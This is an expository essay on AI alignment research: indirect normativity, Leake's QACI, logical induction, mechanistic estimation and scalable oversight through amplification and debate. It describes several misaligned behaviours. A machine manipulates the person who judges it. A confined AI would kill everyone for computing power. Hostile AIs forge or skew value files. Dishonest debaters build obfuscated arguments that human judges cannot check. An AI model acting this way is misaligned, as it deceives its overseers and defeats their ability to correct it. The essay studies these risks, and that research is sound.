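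*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares Christiano's definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them, but mathematicians can prove that about one number in 8.8 × 10^29 below that limit is prime. There is no such theorem about how people's values change over centuries of reflection, so a machine would have to estimate the result from weaker evidence.

In a more everyday example from Leake's dialogue, strictly calculating whether a boy is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle might require simulating the universe from its beginning, but anyone who knows him can make a sensible guess. When another character objects that people can guess this because they are human, the reply is that the machine could ask people.

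Even if the machine's estimates eventually became good, it might do damage first. One participant in the 2012 discussion worried that it would consume the whole universe to get enough computing power to run the definition. Another suggested the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for machines that have the right goal but may pursue resources destructively until they understand it. Someone else replied that a machine clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. But almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the machine could learn that resources are useful long before it learned what H would want.

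Leake accepts that the AI in QACI would kill everyone for more computing power if it could, because it cares only about its mathematical problem. The plan is therefore to confine it so that it can affect the world only through the action it outputs. One reader of the dialogue thought an AI under so many constraints would have to be far more intelligent than people to be useful. He preferred a system whose abilities its operators could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary.

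### Could the machine influence the answer?

The goal of Christiano's machine is for H to output a high number. If H simulates the machine while she is still deciding how to judge it, the machine might try to persuade her to adopt a standard that is easy to meet. For example, the simulated machine could display an argument on a screen where it expects her to look. A critic in the 2012 discussion considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

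Another participant answered that H should settle on her standard before she lets the machine into the simulation. The machine could then affect how well it scored, but not the standard. Running it earlier would be as unwise as running any other dangerous AI. But H has to simulate or at least reason about the machine eventually, because otherwise its behaviour could not affect the number. She and her colleagues might also examine it earlier to predict how it would respond to various standards. The protection therefore depends on their judgment and self-control.

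In QACI, the first question is the same whatever the machine does, and the user answers it before the machine exists. This leaves the machine much less room to influence her. But somebody might launch another, dangerous AI during the hypothetical week, and it could manipulate the user or write the answer itself. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.

The 2021 definition separates the people who judge a future from the people who would live in it, so that the machine can't do well just by making the inhabitants easy to please. But Christiano noted that someone in the chain might realise an earlier mistake had led to her existence. She might keep quiet, because correcting the mistake would mean her future never happened. If everyone favoured the future in which they found themselves, the machine would also lose its reason to gather resources on people's behalf. Christiano did not know how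 to deal with this, and thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of the problem.

### Does the mathematics pick out the right person?

A search for the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may find something other than the person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described several ways this could happen. Definitions of this kind often measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the recordings of her behaviour. If the laws of physics can be written briefly enough, that program may describe the entire universe and specify where in it the recordings are found, without separating the person from everything around her.

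The program might also describe a world in which somebody with much more computing power is simulating the person. The simulator could reproduce all the recorded behaviour and interfere as soon as H began to consider the machine's goal. Perfect agreement with the recordings would not rule this out, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6 fits both "add two each time" and "add two each time until somebody decides otherwise".

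Leake distinguishes accidental mistakes in locating the file from deliberate attacks. Suppose 70% of the weight falls on the right location, where the user gives action A a score of 0.6 and action B a score of 0.4. If the other 30% falls on random locations whose scores average 0.5 for both actions, A wins by 0.57 to 0.43. But if a hostile AI controls those locations and gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, B wins by 0.58 to 0.42. Leake hopes that random errors will cancel out, and that a bargaining rule called Rose, or better decision theory worked out by the user, would limit what attackers could gain.

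QACI also needs signatures that people can compute easily but the AI cannot feasibly compute. Leake and Persson suggest that people could make them with a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary computers. The mathematics thus relies on people keeping a computational advantage over a machine they expect to be much more intelligent than they are.

Even a definition that identified the right brain would depend on how the designer modelled it and where she placed it. People tend to be less generous when they are hungry, but *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the experience of hunger may be part of what makes them care about others, so it is unclear whether the designer should leave hunger out. The length of the simulation could also matter. The essay concludes that such technical decisions involve hidden ethical ones, and it favours coherent extrapolated volition,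 partly because it seems more democratic.

By contrast, a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's 2012 design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. Both views seem right, since the designer has to choose a person and the conditions in which that person will think, but not a moral theory.

Those conditions would be very strange. A participant in the 2012 discussion thought that someone forced to spend her life on a moral question might become mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H could make her surroundings as pleasant as she liked. The participant then worried that she would enjoy herself and put off the question indefinitely. Christiano expected that discovering he was hypothetical would change his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. Another participant feared that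 if people's real values are partly selfish, H and her colleagues would make the machine serve their own interests instead of those of the people outside.

### Does the definition always have a value?

H might start a program that never finishes, and so never output a number. The definition could stop any program after, say, a million years of running time, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run calculations of any length. He thought it impossible to protect her completely without creating problems of self-reference.

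One suggestion was to keep the limit but let H ask an oracle whether a given program would ever finish. Turing's argument shows that no program could answer this for every program, but a definition can still refer to the oracle's answers. This would cover ordinary programs but not programs that consult the oracle themselves, because Turing's argument applies to those too.

QACI partly protects against this. The programs that locate the file must always finish, and if an answer does not produce a proper scoring function, the definition moves on to the next candidate. One endless chain of questions would therefore not ruin the whole calculation, but if every candidate failed, the machine would have nothing to guide it.

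A definition can also refer to its own result. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of an oracle that can tell him his considered judgment about any other question. That judgment is whatever he would conclude by the same process, with the same oracle. The definition is circular, so it may have no consistent answer, as when he always concludes the opposite of what the oracle tells him on a yes-or-no question.

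Letting the oracle answer randomly solves this problem. If the oracle says yes with probability p, the contrary person says yes with probability 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/2, so an oracle that tosses a fair coin correctly represents his judgment. *Implementing our considered judgment* notes that Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one such solution. For a single question, let R(p) be the probability that the person says yes, and suppose that it changes continuously with p. R(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

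But there may be more than one solution. If the person always agrees with the oracle, then R(p) = p, and every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. The theorem guarantees only that a solution exists, so the designer would need another rule to choose one.

### The debate over QACI since 2023

Leake presented QACI as a foundation that needed much more work. Leake, who had no formal mathematical training, asked readers to find and fix errors in the mathematics, and particularly wanted someone who understood physics to check whether hostile AIs elsewhere in a quantum multiverse could forge the files the definition relies on. Other open problems included confining the AI and adapting QACI to a machine that acts more than once. One participant in the later debate described QACI as research into which goal would be safe, leaving aside how to make a machine pursue it, so even a flawless definition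 would solve only part of the problem.

In the 2024 discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a critic asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, caused disasters because their values were bad or because they reasoned badly about good ones. If many people's values would remain bad even after reflection, QACI needs a way to choose the right user. If the problem was poor reasoning, an AI might make similar mistakes before it fully understood its goal.

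QACI's defender was 60% confident that both men, and almost everyone else, would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. He was equally confident that an AI would be less prone to overconfidence than powerful people are, because people evolved to deceive themselves in order to deceive others. He also wanted to add a principle against doing harm, but the existing version refers directly to the user's values and beliefs, and QACI tries to avoid such direct references. At 60% confidence, it would be reckless to rely on his answers alone, and he said he would not want to stake the fate of the universe on the claim about AI.

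The defender said he would be fairly comfortable with a machine that maximised Bankman-Fried's extrapolated values, but the critic was not comfortable even with one that maximised his own. He thought someone living in an ordinary society might have different values from the same person with control of the universe, and should not necessarily trust that later self. He would rather work on better ways for people to reason together, design a process that most of them could justifiably trust, and then define the machine's goal in terms of that process. His proposal is still indirect normativity, but people would have to do much of the philosophical work that Christiano hoped to leave to H.

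## Estimating a value that cannot be calculated

Christiano's and Leake's definitions both rely on a machine that can make good guesses about a calculation it will never finish. The machine can use these guesses to make a choice and to decide whether to think longer first.

### When to stop calculating

Suppose a machine has two options. Under its definition of value, option A is worth 5, and option B is worth 10 if a certain mathematical statement is true and 0 if it is false. Nobody has proved or refuted the statement, and the machine gives it a probability of 0.4. The expected value of B is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so if the machine has to act now, it should choose A.

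If the machine can settle the lemma first, it will choose B if the lemma holds and A if it fails. Before it starts, its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The calculation is therefore worth up to 2, and if the delay and electricity would reduce the value by more than that, the machine should choose A straight away.

A calculation can be valuable even if it might not settle the question. Suppose a weekend's search would find a proof half the time if the lemma holds, and never if it fails. The machine then has a 0.2 chance of finding a proof and getting 10. Otherwise, the probability of the lemma drops to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the machine chooses A. The expected result is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, which is 1 more than the machine would get by choosing A without searching.

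Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such decisions in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss caused by the delay. A machine should carry out the most valuable computation available, and act once no computation has positive value.

Working out the exact value of every possible computation could take longer than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore suggest valuing each step as if the machine had to act immediately after it. This shortcut can make the machine stop computing too early. Suppose the first stage of an attempted proof would move the probability of the lemma from 0.4 to either 0.35 or 0.45. B would be worth at most 4.5, so the machine would choose A in either case. The shortcut therefore gives this stage a value of 0, even if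 a second stage would settle the lemma.

### Prices on mathematical statements

All these figures depend on the machine giving the lemma a probability of 0.4, so it matters where that probability comes from. If it were 0.01, settling the lemma would seem to be worth only 0.05, and the machine might never discover that B was worth 10.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard for probabilities of this kind. The standard uses an imaginary market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.4. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proven statements. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

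The traders in this market are computer programs that read the history of prices each day and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses under every assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out, much as Hacking treated possible worlds. A market meets their logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. "Efficiently" means fast in the same sense as for Kemeny's rule, with n as the size of the input.

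Suppose the share in "the lemma holds" costs 40 cents and the share in "the lemma fails" costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving $1. A single mistake is harmless because the trader gains only 10 cents. But if this happened with one lemma after another forever, the trader could collect 10 cents each time without risk. In a market that meets the standard, the sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1.

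The same reasoning applies to less obvious patterns. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) puts it, if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic and the prices don't come to reflect it, a clever trader can use the method to exploit the market. If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this before anyone has run the program on every input. If nobody has an efficient way to predict remote digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Hacking allowed a bettor to choose 1/10, but this standard requires it in the long run.

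They also describe a program that sets suitable prices. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, limiting each one's budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^(−n) on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The large trader's total gain can never reach $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

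The search always succeeds because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would place an order at every price. If the trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, it does neither at some price in between. Christiano used similar reasoning to find a consistent answer for the contrary person and his oracle.

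### The long run and this afternoon

In a market that meets the standard, every price converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability. The prices of provable statements approach $1, and those of refutable statements approach $0. If one statement implies another, the first statement's price converges to a limit no higher than the second's.

None of this has to happen by any particular date. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with random numbers, the market would still meet the standard, because mistakes on a finite number of days give a trader only limited gains.

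Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can give, for every provable statement, a date after which its price will stay within a chosen distance of $1. Suppose a program could. To find out whether a statement is provable, someone could search for a proof and also use the program to find the dates after which the price would have to stay above 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on if a proof existed. If the statement is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1, so it will eventually be below one of these thresholds after the date given for it. The procedure would therefore determine, for every statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do.

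If somebody completed the definition of the hundred deliberators and supplied all the missing data, the deliberators' verdict would be a mathematical statement with a price. But a trader that predicts such verdicts well might soon use up its budget, because its bets would stay open until someone proved the verdicts, and a proof might require simulating the whole ten thousand years. The prices could improve sooner if short discussions, which take less computation to simulate, followed the same patterns as long ones. The theorems on logical induction don't show whether they do, since that depends on how people reflect.

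Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. It could assign the lemma a probability, but it would not decide whether to spend the weekend looking for a proof.

### Expectations without a utility function

The machine also has to use probabilities to estimate the value of an option. The usual method is to average a utility function over complete descriptions of how the world might turn out.

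Demski argues against a strict version of this picture, which he calls "reductive utility". On this view, worlds are described in more or less physical terms, utility depends only on those descriptions, and a program can compute the utility of any world to any desired accuracy. The last condition rules out some simple preferences, such as the one about ever pressing a button. In Demski's version, the machine gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

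Demski thinks an agent needs consistent expectations about events it can think about, and doesn't need to evaluate whole worlds. He draws on the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which assigns values directly to events. An event's value must be the average of the values of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Option B has a value of 4 in this sense even though nobody knows whether the lemma holds.

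The same approach works for the button. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The expected utility is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the remaining probabilities are 1/4 for a later press and 1/2 for none, or 1/3 and 2/3 when rescaled to add up to 1. The expected utility falls to about −3.3, and after a second day without a press it falls to −6. These updates are easy, although no program can compute the utility function itself. A sensible machine would press the button at once and get 10.

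Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the machine may update its expectations in any way that traders cannot easily exploit. He acknowledges that if the machine benefits from waiting, it might put off pressing the button for ever while always expecting to press it later. Its beliefs would be coherent, because no finite number of days could refute them, but its designers might strongly object to the result.

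A critic who later reviewed Demski's post doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and argued that expectations can be uncomputable too. Suppose somebody picks a program at random by tossing coins, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The critic agreed with Demski that utility should not have to refer to microscopic physics, but thought he still had to say what language the events are described in, how the machine updates their values, and what this guarantees.

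In another discussion of the post, Demski said he had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate three separate points: people can define beliefs on events, they can define utility on events, and an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if the agent only ever uses expectations. This clarifies his position but doesn't address the example of the random program.

Demski seems right that a machine can have reasonable expectations about a utility it cannot compute, but coherence alone is a weak requirement. A machine that gives the lemma a probability of 0.9 and values B at 9 is as coherent as one that gives it 0.4 and values B at 4, yet the two make opposite choices. Demski also notes that the expectations can be extremely hard to compute if the machine's initial probabilities are complicated.

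### When an expected utility exists

Sometimes there is no average utility to estimate. Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 2, the second 1/4 and 4, the third 1/8 and 8, and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. If every other utility is negative, the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that this is hard to avoid for a very open-minded agent. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate. If its utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers. The proof uses the fact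 that short programs can produce enormous outputs. The largest output among the first n programs grows faster than any computable function of n, so infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to outweigh their small probabilities.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and values what it perceives. If its computable utility function is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them. The simplest solution is a bounded function. Leake's QACI already has one, since its scores lie between 0 and 1. Designers could also consider fewer hypotheses, or let utility depend on something other than perceptions.

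De Blanc also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that would generate everything the agent perceives. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value can be finite, unlike that of an unbounded computable utility function. Suppose the nth hypothesis on a list has a probability of about 2^(−n). A program can specify that hypothesis by giving its number, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the utility grows far too slowly to outweigh the falling probability.

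Even with a bounded utility function, there may be no best policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time t. Acting at time 2 earns 0.5 and acting at time 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones, to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. They show that a best policy exists if utility is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines the utility of the whole to any desired precision.

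Wyeth and Hutter also ask when a program can approximate expected utility from below, by producing estimates that rise towards the right number. They prove that a program can do this if the utility function is continuous and non-negative and can itself be approximated from below. However, some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and no algorithm can remove all such hypotheses. Researchers often treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance and assuming the worst possible continuation, and their result relies on averaging this way.

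How the end of an interaction is interpreted can change what the agent should do. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50% risk each time that the interaction ends first. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, and the weight halves at each step after that. The safe policy is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is 1. The risky policy is worth 2/3 if the end means death. If the end only means that the hypothesis has stopped predicting, and the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

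Approximating from below also doesn't show when an estimate is good enough. A program can approximate Chaitin's constant from below by running more and more programs and adding up the probabilities of those that halt, but it cannot calculate how much is still missing. If the current estimates are 5 for A and 4 for B, B's estimate might later overtake A's. To choose A with confidence, the machine would need an upper limit on the value of B.

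### Estimating from the structure of the definition

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the more practical question of how to get an accurate estimate with a limited amount of computation. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of its definition, and assumes that different parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone finds another connection.

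ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating this by testing random inputs would take about 10^18 tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If the conditions tend to occur together, however, multiplying these estimates could give a result that is far too low.

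ARC wants estimates derived from the structure of a program, which it calls mechanistic estimates. Suppose a program takes n binary digits as input, and the available argument suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the program on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator would return 100/2^n, because it counts those hundred outputs as 1 and, without an explanation that applies to the other inputs, keeps its estimate for them at 0. To generalise, it would need an argument for why the output is 1.

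ARC conjectured in 2025 that for every kind of neural network, a mechanistic estimator can be as accurate as random sampling in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be as long as the network's own description, and people may not be able to understand it. The estimator must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation cannot simply contain the answer. A stronger version of the conjecture is that the explanation can be found during training with about as much computation as the training itself, which would roughly double the total computation.

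The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). It deals with randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks that pass numbers through successive layers, and estimates their average output over random inputs without running any inputs through them.

For example, many networks have units that replace negative inputs with 0. If the inputs to such a unit follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a short calculation gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the units' averages, how the units vary together and, for greater accuracy,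 how their distribution departs from a bell curve.

For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only networks with certain smooth activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

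The method did especially well on rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about the probability of an event that happens once in half a million cases, because the sample will probably contain no examples of it. With a similar amount of arithmetic, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of roughly that size with a typical error of less than 30%.

ARC's larger plan uses a function that scores how good an AI's outputs are. The function has to be mathematically well defined, but it can be slow and impractical, so an unactionable definition might be enough. Developers would estimate how often the AI would cause a catastrophe and keep training it until the estimate was acceptably low.

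*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods ARC has developed that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions to random logical puzzles. ARC has also set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

Trained networks are harder to estimate than random ones because training can make particular departures from a bell curve important, and the current method would miss them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the first step in a proof by induction. ARC hopes to supply advice about which departures to track and to update that advice at every step of training, but has not yet shown how. Estimating the deliberators' verdict would be harder still, because people's minds are not random networks and nobody has a record of their development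 that could serve as advice.

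## The view that the definition should be replaced by judgments people can supervise

Some researchers want to replace the hundred deliberators' verdict, which a machine would have to estimate, with many small judgments that a person can make and check. For example, a person can compare two short arguments, check a subtotal, or say whether it is acceptable to close a clinic without warning. If a hard question breaks down into questions this small, people can supervise the machine's answer by supervising each piece.

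The basic idea is factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that she can solve in a manageable time. Iterated amplification and debate are two ways of getting machines to do most of the work.

### HCH and iterated amplification

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes factored cognition to an extreme. Suppose Rosa has an hour to choose between two hospital budgets. She can ask copies of herself smaller questions, such as how many patients each budget would help and what a town would lose if its clinic closed. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies, down to a bottom level where they must answer alone. If everyone above the bottom asks ten questions and there are six levels below Rosa, the hierarchy contains 1,111,111 people, whose hours add up to about 127 years.

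HCH is a specification because, once somebody fixes the time limit, the number of questions, the number of levels and the information available, the answer depends only on how Rosa would respond to what she reads. HCH is also unactionable, because nobody can copy a person. But each level does the same kind of work as the level below, so a machine might learn to imitate the hierarchy one level at a time.

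Iterated amplification is meant to do this, and the AI researcher Beth Barnes explained its steps in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). First, a model learns to imitate Rosa answering small questions alone. Rosa then takes on harder questions, passes parts of them to the model and combines its answers. A second model learns to imitate Rosa and the first model working together, so it stands in for a hierarchy two levels deep. Rosa then works with the second model, and so on. Seven rounds would cover all seven levels, and Rosa would never have to do more than split questions and combine answers. To save human time, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which models learn to do the splitting and combining too.

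Mistakes can build up from level to level. Suppose the first model gets 99% of small questions right, and each answer higher up is right only if all ten answers below it are. If the mistakes are independent, about 90% of answers are right one level up, and only about 37% two levels up. Rosa may notice some mistakes, and many answers don't depend on every one of their parts, so the real figures could be much better.

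### Debate

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to its end, without having to hear everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

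The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues think the claim should be tested by experiment, and researchers have since run some experiments with human judges.

Having an opponent can also reduce the number of steps. If there are 1,024 destinations and a person can compare only two at a time, amplification needs ten levels of comparisons, like a knockout tournament. A debate needs only two moves, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

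Irving and colleagues show what debate could achieve in theory by replacing the human judge with a fast program, in the same sense as for Kemeny's rule, and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The questions this judge can settle then depend on how much help it has.

| Help | What the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions that a fast method can answer (the class P) | How many disagreements does this ranking have? |
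| One adviser | Questions where a yes has a short proof (NP) | Does any ranking have at most 4 disagreements? |
| Two opposed advisers | Questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) | Can the first player force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves? |

"Modest" memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, and the number of moves in the debate is limited in the same way. Most computer scientists believe that each row covers more questions than the one above it, but nobody has proved this.

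A second adviser can help a judge apply Kemeny's rule. If there is no short proof that a ranking is the best one, a single adviser may be unable to convince the judge. In a debate, Alice proposes a ranking and Bob tries to find a better one. If she proposes B>A>C in the five-voter example, he can answer with A>B>C, and the judge counts 5 disagreements for her ranking and 4 for his. If she proposes A>B>C, there is no better ranking for him to find. Even with sixty options, the judge only has to count disagreements. Bob's failure is good evidence for Alice's ranking, provided that he would have found a better one if it existed.

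Irving and colleagues also tried a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start, so the exact rules of a debate can greatly affect how often the judge is right.

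### Finding one wrong number in a million

Debate works especially well for sums. Suppose Alice says that 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 add up to 32, when they add up to 31. She has to give subtotals for the two halves of the list that add up to 32, so at least one must be wrong. She says 9 for the first four numbers, which is correct, and 23 for the last four, which isn't. Bob challenges the 23. Alice then says that the first two of those four numbers make 14 and the other two make 9. Bob challenges the 9. Alice says the last two numbers are 2 and 7, Bob challenges the 7, and the judge checks the list and finds a 6.

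Suppose the list has 1,048,576 numbers. This is 2^20, so one number is left after 20 rounds of halving. The judge has checked 20 additions and looks up a single number. If Alice's total is wrong, she can choose which half to put the error in, but she can't get rid of it, because two correct subtotals would add up to a correct total. If her total is right, she can give correct subtotals for whichever half Bob names, and the last number will be what she says it is.

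This saves the judge nearly all the work but saves the debaters none. Bob needs the correct subtotals to know which half to name, and computing them takes about a million additions. If Alice's error were in a single number and Bob chose halves at random, he would reach the error about once in a million debates.

Alice and Bob can divide many other claims in the same way. They can settle how many prime numbers lie below an enormous limit by halving the range until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. They can also divide a simulation by time. Alice states the simulation's state at the end and halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this until the judge only has to check a single step.

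In principle, they could even debate the hundred deliberators' verdict like this, if somebody completed the definition and each moment of the discussion followed from the last by fixed rules. Ten thousand years contain about 316 billion seconds, so 39 halvings would narrow the dispute to less than a second. But Bob could name the right half only if he knew the state of the discussion after five thousand years. In a debate, the debaters have to do the calculation that the judge can't, and they may not be able to do it either.

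A simulation that involves chance is harder to divide. Suppose each step includes the toss of a fair coin, and Alice reports twenty heads in a row. Heads is a plausible result for any one toss, so the judge will find nothing wrong with any step, even though the chance of such a run is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues had no general solution.

They also doubted whether halving would always work for claims that combine different kinds of evidence. It works perfectly when the considerations add up, but often they don't. For example, closing a clinic might do little harm if patients can take the bus to the next one, and cutting the bus service might do little harm if the clinic stays open. Doing both could leave people without treatment. A judge who examined only one of the cuts would miss this, unless a debater could make the connection between them the subject of the dispute.

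### Flaws that nobody can find

The result about two opposed advisers assumes that the advisers have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates about physics questions between people, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

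They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows it has factors, but nobody has published them. Suppose Alice claims it has none. She picks a suitable number X and says there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he doesn't know which. If he always knew which one to challenge, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor.

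An opponent can raise the same objection to an honest argument. Bob might present the quick test with a proof that it works, and Alice might reply that the proof contains a mistake but she can't say where. In both disputes, one side claims there is a flaw but can't point to it, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. They had more trouble with physics, where, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument about every question they had been studying. She would support her answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She would then defend that claim in the same way, and so on, until she was either defending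 something true or had a large stock of false claims to argue from. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had twenty or thirty parts with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win.

They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. In complexity terms, if the debaters can use only fast methods, the judge can trust only what one debater could prove alone to a judge who can make random checks, so the second debater would add very little. Amplification may have the same limit, since Rosa could receive ten plausible answers, one of them wrong, from models that could not identify the wrong one.

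### Making Alice write everything down

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her full reasoning in advance, in steps small enough for a person to judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the reasoning is. An honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to work out the answer, even if the opponent's computing power is unlimited. Alice could no longer claim that RSA-2048 has no factors just by dividing the range in two, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

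Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if people could verify a solution by reflecting on it at enormous length, a judge could verify it with a fixed number of judgments and the help of two competing AI systems. This applies directly to idealised reflection, but the systems would have to write out the reflection, which would amount to a million person-years if a hundred people talked for ten thousand years. The systems would also need to predict accurately how a person would judge each step.

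People don't always judge the same thing in the same way, so doubly-efficient debate also has a version with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it clearly flawed.

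This is efficient only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. If a conclusion requires a yes on each of a thousand independent judgments, lowering the chance of each yes from 100% to 99.9% cuts the chance of the conclusion to about 37%. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to these probabilities.

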